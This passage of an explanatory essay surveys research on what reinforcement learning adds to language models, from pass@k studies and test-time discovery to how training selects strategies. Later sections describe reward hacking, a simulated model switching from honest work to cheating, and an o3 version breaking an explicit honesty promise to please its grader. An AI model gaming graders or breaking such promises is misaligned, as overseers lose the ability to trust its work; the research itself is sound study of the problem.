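Changing the RL algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, and each left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. But a model of the same design that was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat the base model at every k. A network with 7 billion parameters could therefore represent strategies that RL had not found.

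### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also score higher because it stops in time. Tests usually limit the number of tokens in an answer, and an unfinished answer earns nothing. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated this effect from the others in 20 released RL models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All of them had started from models that already reasoned at length, a case that Yue and colleagues had mostly left open. Yang compared each RL model with its starting model, using eight attempts per problem, and divided the change in pass@1 into three parts:

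- Finishing is the gain from completing more answers within the limit.
- Reliability is the gain from getting more of the completed answers right.
- Reach is the RL model's score on problems where the starting model completed all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the reverse happened.

Suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After RL, it finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. Leaving reach aside, finishing more answers accounts for (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.6, or 18 points of the 24-point gain, and greater reliability accounts for 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.5), or 6 points.

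With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Given more tokens, the starting models closed most of that gap without training. Where they already had enough tokens, the gain was mainly in reliability. Reach accounted for at most 2.1 percentage points on any of Yang's four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

Yang then examined 144 physics problems that an RL model had solved and its starting model had got wrong all eight times. Only five turned out to be real differences. In one group of 121, the starting models solved 87 when given 56 more attempts. This was expected, because a model with a 5% pass rate fails eight times in a row about two thirds of the time.

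Using only eight attempts overstates how common new ability is, so Yang's low figure for reach is stronger evidence than it may seem. But reach is a net figure, so a model that gained ten problems and lost ten others would have a reach of about zero. Yang also counts a gain as finishing or reliability if the starting model never solved the problem but sometimes failed to finish it. Such problems supplied between a tenth and a third of the total gain, and even with 64,000 tokens the starting models solved fewer than half of the ones that the RL-trained models got right.

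Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined a small model's internal features as well as its answers. They found that RL mostly strengthened features connected with layout, such as the start of a new step or the marks around a final answer. When they strengthened the same features in the base model by hand, its score for giving the right answer in the right format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the RL model's 17.5%. Its score without the format requirement changed much less.

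In a second test, Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had got wrong before RL and right afterwards. They gave the original model 64 attempts at each:

| Attempts | Share of the 29 problems solved by the base model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% |
| 8 | 78% |
| 32 | 97% |
| 64 | 100% |

RL had taught the model nothing here it couldn't already do. But these are school-level problems, and the base model solved almost a quarter of them on the first attempt, on average. The "before" score came from always choosing the most likely token, which gives a model only one attempt at each problem. When Du and colleagues trained another model for 2,000 more steps, its score without the format requirement rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training seemed to improve its reasoning.

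### Problems the base model never solved

The case for new ability comes mostly from puzzles that the starting model fails however many attempts it gets. *ProRL* (2025) trained a model for much longer than usual. According to Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) in *RL Grokking Recipe*, its main evidence is that the model could solve more of certain two-dimensional letter puzzles, on which the base model had done poorly. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes a model that reads images of mazes. On mazes with two or more turns, the base model found no route in up to 512 attempts. After RL, it solved about 10% of the mazes with two turns.

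In their own experiment, Sun and colleagues adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured symbols on a tape. They invented a programming language for the factories and generated new puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. One family of puzzles asks for a factory that accepts only tapes containing a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A language model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each.

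GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve the model, because every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases that its factory handled correctly. The model improved at first but soon stalled, with fewer than one attempt in 10,000 passing every test. So they used partial credit only for the first 100 or so steps, then switched back to pass or fail. For about 450 more steps, the model still passed less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate rose sharply, ending close to 100%.

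The model made 768 attempts per step, or about 346,000 over those 450 steps. At a pass rate of 0.5%, only about four attempts per step would succeed. The warm-up had brought the model to a point where the reward gave it some information to learn from. The final reward was the same one that had failed without the warm-up.

Zero successes in 12,800 attempts doesn't prove that the base model could never have produced a solution, because its average pass rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 4,000. But a rise from that rate or lower to nearly 100% is, in practice, far more than a gain in reliability. In related tests, models trained this way could handle harder puzzles of the same kind and combine skills they had learned separately, but they did badly when a puzzle needed a different kind of idea.

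In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model with RL, using no human-written solutions in that training. Pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that RL first discovers new reasoning patterns and then sharpens their use.

The early rise conflicts with Yue and colleagues' finding that coverage shrinks. However, the training encouraged longer answers and gradually raised the length limit from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, so some of the rise may come from attempts that the original model would have ended too soon. Tang and colleagues describe the new patterns as "dormant" in the pretrained model. They also think that RL can't supply mathematical concepts or proof techniques missing from pretraining, but their experiments didn't test this.

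### Why the studies disagree

These studies used different models, rewards and numbers of attempts:

| Study | Parameters | Attempts by the starting model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion | Up to 1,024 | Base models overtake RL models |
| Yang | 1.5 to 32 billion | 8, with more on some problems | Reach of at most 2.1 points |
| Du and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 64 | Base model solves all 29 problems |
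| Sun and colleagues | 4 billion | 128 | From 0% to nearly 100% |
| Tang and colleagues | 1 trillion | 1,024 | Pass@1024 rises, then levels off |

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) offers the best explanation of how RL can find new solutions while pass@k falls. If p is the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much. With k = 256, this factor is 256 when p is 0 but almost zero when p is 1/8. A model that solves a problem once in eight training attempts therefore already has a pass@256 close to 100% on that problem, and further training on it can barely improve that figure. But the extra training can make the model favour one kind of solution, which harms pass@256 on other problems.

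Chen and colleagues followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early on. A larger number went from solvable to unsolvable, and that number kept growing, so the total number of solvable problems fell. Some of these changes must be luck, because a model with a pass rate of 0.2% on a problem fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

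Stronger evidence comes from an intervention by Chen and colleagues, who updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the model learns nothing when every attempt fails. Chen and colleagues instead scored each failure as −1 without subtracting the average, which taught the model to make its failed answers less likely and shifted some of the probability to answers that worked.

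A refined version of this method gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. On the 2025 AIME, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems. The method's pass@1 was also slightly lower than GRPO's. All of these experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and one set of training problems.

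In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) kept the same kind of reward but changed the search method. Evolution strategies randomly change the parameters in copies of a model, measure each copy's reward, and move the model towards the better copies. After training on easy problems, GRPO scored below the base model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised both scores on average, though they improved pass@1 less than GRPO did. So a pass-or-fail reward alone does not make a model lose solutions.

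Studies disagree about how the length of training affects a model's reach. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that RL first narrows what a model can solve and expands it only after prolonged training. Tang and colleagues found early expansion with no later narrowing, while Chen and colleagues found early expansion followed by losses. Across the models Yang studied, the number of training steps had almost no correlation with reach. A later version of ProRL, trained for 3,000 steps, accounted for two of the five real differences Yang found. But across Yang's main physics set and one of the mathematics sets, it reliably solved only three problems that its starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts.

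Reinforcement learning may find more new strategies when it starts from a larger model. Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps, while a version with 104 billion parameters scored 71.7% after 5,200. But these are pass@1 scores, so they don't show which model gained more new solutions. Yang found slightly more reach in most of the models with at least 7 billion parameters. For the largest, the gain fell from 1.3 points to 0.4 when a more lenient marker accepted answers in unusual forms.

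The answer also depends on whether one counts steps or whole solutions. In a random sample of Yang's comparisons, a person confirmed ten steps that appeared in an RL model's correct solution but not in the starting model's failed one. Nine of them appeared elsewhere in the starting model's attempts. But in the earlier example of a 50-step proof, greater reliability at each familiar step was enough to make the whole proof achievable. Using old abilities more reliably can therefore produce a new ability when a problem is long enough. GSM8K problems take only a few steps, so they are poorly suited to testing for this effect.

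The model still has to produce a success before RL can reinforce it. Yang repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 60 hard physics problems, and its pass rate on them rose from 10% to 28%. It did no better on 293 other hard problems. Giving the model hints about the physics changed how it wrote during training, but did not clearly help it with new problems. That run had at most 60 updates, so a longer one might have had wider effects.

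### Training on a single open problem

For an unsolved problem, an agent needs one result that is better than anything known, rather than a high average score. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) uses RL on one such problem at a time. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains a language model on its own attempts at the problem, and it doesn't matter if the model becomes worse at everything else.

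One of the problems is the minimum overlap problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955. In it, one divides the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups, A and B, and counts, for each whole number d, the pairs in which a number from A exceeds a number from B by exactly d. The aim is to make the largest of these counts as small as possible. As n grows, the smallest achievable value approaches some fraction of n, and mathematicians knew only that this fraction lies between 0.379005 and 0.380927. Finding a suitable function, in effect a better way to divide the numbers, lowers the upper figure, and a computer can easily check the result.

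TTT-Discover searches as follows:

1. Choose earlier solutions from an archive to improve on. The rule resembles AlphaZero's, with a bonus for solutions the method has rarely tried, but it values a solution by the best result that came from it, not the average.
2. Have the model write 512 programs that try to improve on the chosen solutions.
3. Run the programs, score the results and add them to the archive.
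4. Train the model on these attempts, giving much more weight to the best ones.
5. Repeat 50 times.

In step 4, the method maximises log E[e^(βR)] instead of the average reward E[R]. Suppose three attempts earn 0, 0.5 and 1, and β is 4. An ordinary update that subtracts the average reward would weight them −0.5, 0 and +0.5. TTT-Discover divides each e^(βR) by the average of the three and subtracts 1, which gives −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60. It therefore discourages the middle attempt and learns mainly from the best one.

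Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI, at a cost of about $500 per problem. They also gave the untrained model the same number of attempts, 25,600, without an archive:

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | 25,600 attempts, no training | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
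| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix program on an A100 chip, in microseconds | 4,532 | none | 9,220 | 2,198 |

TTT-Discover set a record on three of these four problems. The matrix program is the clearest case. In 25,600 attempts, the starting model wrote nothing even half as fast as the best human program, while the trained model wrote a program twice as fast as the human one. On the overlap problem, the starting model also beat the earlier record, so part of that success came from pretraining and a large number of attempts.

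The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because TTT-Discover also had the archive. OpenEvolve, a method that reuses earlier attempts without training the model, did worse than TTT-Discover on all three mathematical problems. But this wasn't a fair test, because OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many attempts ran out of space.

The new results came from familiar techniques. For the first autocorrelation inequality, the model's programs first used standard gradient methods, then linear programming, and finally reduced computation by considering only the constraints that were close to binding. No person suggested these changes. The method also depended on a graded reward, in which a slightly faster program or a slightly better bound scores slightly more. It would have nothing to improve on in a problem where everything short of a complete proof earns 0.

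A model trained to strongly favour its best attempts may abandon an idea that scores badly now but would have led to better results later. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a curiosity bonus to the same kind of training. A second network learns to predict how the language model's internal state will change after each token. When the language model picks a token other than its most likely choice, it receives a bonus that depends on the second network's error in predicting the change. The bonus shrinks as training goes on.

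Feng and colleagues tested CURIO on six mathematical problems and compared it with the same training without the bonus. Averaged over three runs, CURIO did better on five, by as much as 18.3%, and matched the best known result on the sixth, packing circles into a square. Its programs also varied more in structure. Feng and colleagues caution that a badly predicted token isn't necessarily a new idea. The bonus is a second reward that people designed, like the ones that helped agents explore *Montezuma's Revenge*.

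### The proofs of 2026

AI systems have since solved much more famous problems. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast algorithm can do it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that L = BPL, meaning that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

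In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified, simplified and clarified the argument. In December, Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, explains that an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. A formal version also passed computer proof checkers.

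These results contradict Glukhov's view that inventions are human creations. Nobody had written down the construction for the Unique Games Conjecture, so the model can't have copied it from its pretraining text. But the results don't show that RL was responsible. The accounts name the models or their developers and describe how people or programs checked the proofs, but the companies do not appear to have published how much RL the models had, how many attempts failed, or how well the pretrained models would have done on the same problems.

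Even with those figures, dividing the credit into shares might not make sense, because pretraining, RL and repeated attempts multiply each other's effects, as width and height do in a rectangle's area. Suppose a pretrained model would find a certain proof once in a billion attempts, RL raises this to once in 10,000, and the company then makes 10,000 attempts. The chance of finding the proof is 63%. Without RL it would be about 1 in 100,000. With RL but only one attempt it would be 1 in 10,000, and without pretraining it would be practically zero.

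RL and search are also hard to separate. A reasoning model can try an idea, detect that it fails and try another, all within one long attempt. This is search, but the model may have learned to do it through RL.

Someone could still measure how much each factor matters by giving the pretrained model the same software and number of attempts as the model that found the proof, and seeing how far it got. Yuksekgonul and colleagues could compare their model before and after its final training because the starting model was public. Only OpenAI can run the comparison for the Unique Games Conjecture.

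## When several strategies earn reward, which one does training find?

An RL update can strengthen only behaviour that the agent has tried. When several strategies earn reward, the one that training finds depends on how often the agent tries each one at the start and how much reward each one earns.

### A shortcut and a better method

Suppose a language model learns to write programs that sort lists, and its reward is the share of test lists that a program sorts correctly. One in 10 of its programs uses a shortcut that works only on short lists and earns 0.8. One in 10,000 uses a general method that works on every list and earns 1. The rest earn 0, so the average reward is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0801.

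To keep the arithmetic simple, give each kind of attempt one adjustable number θ, and make its probability proportional to e^θ. The exact policy gradient then changes each θ in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward)

| Kind of attempt | Probability | Reward minus average | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.072 |
| General method | 0.0001 | 0.92 | 0.000092 |
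| Failure | 0.8999 | −0.08 | −0.072 |

The general method earns more reward, but the shortcut's θ rises about 780 times as fast because the model uses the shortcut much more often. For both θs to rise equally fast at first, the model would have to use the general method in about 1 in 13 attempts when training starts.

As training goes on, the probabilities change as follows:

| Shortcut | General method |
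|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 6,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 30,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 95,000 |

At first the general method becomes slightly more common, because probability shifts from failures to both successful strategies. Once the shortcut accounts for half of all attempts, both the general method and failures become less common as it grows. The average reward also climbs towards 0.8, so the general method's lead over the average shrinks from 0.92 to 0.2.

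If the model followed the exact gradient in tiny steps, the general method would fall to about 1 attempt in 5 million, then recover and eventually overtake the shortcut. But this would take nearly two million times as long as the shortcut's rise from 10% to 90%. A model that learns from samples may never reach that point. When the shortcut accounts for 99.9% of attempts, only about one in 6,000 groups of 16 attempts contains the general method. In 98% of groups, all 16 attempts earn 0.8, so GRPO changes nothing.

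If the two starting rates were swapped and the reward stayed the same, the model would learn the general method straight away and abandon the shortcut as average reward rose past 0.8.

### Early luck

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the AI safety research group Geodesic, uses the same formula to simulate competition between strategies. When two strategies earn the same reward and a third earns less, exact updates favour whichever of the top two starts out more common, and its lead keeps growing. If the two start out equally common, exact updates keep them equal, but learning from samples doesn't. A strategy that happens to come up more often in the first few batches gets more reinforcement, so it comes up more often in later batches too. Two runs with the same starting model and the same reward can therefore end with different behaviour, especially if the batches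 are small and the updates large.

An unlucky early failure can also have a lasting effect. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) describes the "hot stove effect", the tendency to neglect an option after a bad first experience. If the first general sorting program contained a typing error and earned 0, the update would make the general method rarer, so a correct version would have fewer chances to appear and earn reward.

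In another of Geodesic's simulations, the strategy that earns the most is one the designer doesn't want. The model can complete 80% of its tasks honestly, for an average reward of 0.8, or it can cheat and always earn 1. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the model first learns to do the tasks honestly, then switches to cheating with enough further training. With small batches and large updates, some runs discover cheating early and adopt it, even from starting points where exact updates of the same length would have led to honest work. Geodesic stresses that a simulation with three possible actions doesn't prove that language models learn this way.

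### Strategies that look the same in training

Some strategies earn the same reward on every training task. In the five-square corridor, one robot might learn to go right and another to head for the dock. Both earn 1 in every episode, so the reward can't favour either. If someone then swapped the dock and the staircase, only the first robot would fall.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a real agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. Geodesic simulated a similar case in which two motives lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Which motive came to dominate depended on how common each was at the start, and the training curves looked the same either way.

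### Does a trained agent want reward?

An agent might earn a high reward because it is trying to get reward, or because it has learned to pursue something that usually brought reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that the second is more likely for agents trained with policy gradients.

Suppose a person trains a cleaning robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The presses would also have strengthened a plan to get the button pressed if that plan had led the robot to the bin, but the robot never had one. It may later work out what the button does and how to press it, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to press it.

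In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes describing language models in similar terms. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside a model that influences its actions and can gain or lose influence through selection. On this view, reward determines which patterns grow, and these patterns determine what the agent pursues.

One objection to Turner's argument is that training selects agents that earn a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training favours approaching red objects as much as approaching bins. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible.

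Another objection comes from theorems that certain RL algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest return, provided the agent explores enough. These theorems seem to imply that the robot will learn to press its own button if that would bring it the most reward. But a robot in the real world may never explore enough to discover what the button does for it, and here that failure supports Turner's case.

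*When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question on an online forum, reports a broader disagreement. The writer Gwern holds that many kinds of RL algorithm train agents whose goal is reward. This is true of AIXI, whose formula chooses actions by their expected reward. Turner accepts that but doubts that agents trained in practice will resemble AIXI. His argument is strongest for agents that learn habits from reward and weakest for agents that plan by predicting it.

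The most important reply for language models is that they learn about rewards and graders in pretraining, before RL starts, whereas the cleaning robot begins with no idea of a button. A base model's coverage therefore includes motives as well as solutions. Some of its first attempts may already include reasoning about what a grader will check, and if those attempts do well, RL can strengthen the habit. Turner conceded in 2025 that the original argument had overlooked this, and regards the question as an empirical one.

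### Seeking reward and hacking it

An agent that exploits a badly designed reward isn't necessarily seeking reward. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes such exploitation, called reward hacking, from reward-seeking, in which an agent reasons about what would earn reward and acts on the answer.

In a well-known example of reward hacking, a boat in a racing game went round in circles. The agent steering it had no concept of reward, so it wasn't seeking reward. Suppose instead that a model considers writing the expected answers directly into its program, but decides against it because the grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward without hacking it. If it decides the trick would work and uses it, it is both seeking reward and hacking it.

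### Changing what a model expects its grader to reward

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what developers want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI told the two kinds of model apart by changing what models had learned about their graders.

Researchers used a language model to write thousands of articles, memos and other documents about an imaginary world. In one version, OpenAI's grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer the opposite style; in the other, the preferences are reversed. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, one on each version, using about 20 million tokens per copy. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks.

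Giving the grader and the users opposite preferences was important because, in early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes and models inferred that others would share them. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership would want it too.

To measure how far a model sided with the grader, Højmark and colleagues calculated

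Δ = logit(p₁) − logit(p₂)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Here p₁ is how often the model uses a style when the documents describe it as the grader's preference, and p₂ is how often it uses the same style when they describe it as the other party's. A positive Δ means that the model tends to side with the grader. As a check, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had learned to please.

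They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one RL run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, Δ tended to rise during the run when the grader was one of the two parties, and changed little otherwise. The upward trend was stronger on some sets than on others.

In a more serious test, the model had made an explicit promise to be honest but had to break it to complete its task. Half of the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that preferred honesty, and the other half reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with Δ calculated from the two percentages:

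| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. But its behaviour depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader, much more than the early version's did. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

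This is good evidence that RL can make a language model's behaviour depend more on what it expects its grader to reward, and it counts against applying Turner's argument to such models without qualification. It doesn't show that reward was o3's ultimate goal, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by this dependence, which can also occur in a model that seeks approval only as a means to something else. Most of their results also concern one training run.

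Reward hacking and reward-seeking may each make the other more likely. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hack rewards. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the main finding on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. The difference might come from the amount of RL, the tasks or the starting model, or the method might work less well on Olmo. But if the result is right, RL on verifiable rewards doesn't always make a model seek reward.

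### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

The range of training tasks could help explain such differences. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to show how a rare strategy that is useful on every task can overtake common strategies that each work on only one task.

As a simplified example, suppose training includes N kinds of task, with the same total number of attempts whatever N is. The model has a separate trick for each kind, which it uses in 1 in 10 attempts at that kind. It also has a habit of working out what the grader will check, which appears in 1 in 1,000 attempts at every kind of task and raises the reward by the same amount as a trick. Only attempts at one kind of task strengthen a given trick, so each trick grows at a rate proportional to 0.1/N. If the habit transfers perfectly between tasks, it grows at a rate proportional to 0.001. Each trick therefore grows ten times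 as fast as the habit when there are 10 kinds of task, but only a tenth as fast when there are 1,000.

The model in *Physics of RL* also lets skills improve during training. Reward-seeking can win because it earns more at the start or because it improves faster. The rarer it is at first, the more varied the training tasks must be for it to win. These results depend on assumptions that nobody has confirmed for real models, including that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills. A reader also pointed out that arithmetic transfers widely without being a form of reward-seeking. Variety should favour whatever is useful across many tasks, which could equally be careful reasoning.

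Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the wider question of why some traits become more common during RL. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Most arguments about how traits spread are still qualitative, and measurements would give researchers a common way to compare and test them. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on several RL pipelines, and they hope that identifying the pressures behind an unwanted trait will let developers deal with its cause.

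### Predicting what a trained system will do

Knowing the reward lets a forecaster rule out some behaviour. In the sorting example, programs that fail every test become rare whether the model learns the shortcut or the general method. But predicting which it will learn requires knowing how often the starting model uses each and how long training will last. Even then, the forecaster can often give only probabilities, because the first few batches may decide the outcome.

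The training tasks matter as much. If half of the robot's training corridors had the dock on the left, always going right would earn an average of 0.5 under the same reward, while heading for the dock would still earn 1.

Developers can sample a model before RL to estimate how often it uses each strategy, but they may miss rare ones. A strategy that the model uses once in 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000. The model will probably use it at some point in a training run with millions of attempts, and if it earns more reward than the alternatives, it may eventually become the model's main strategy.
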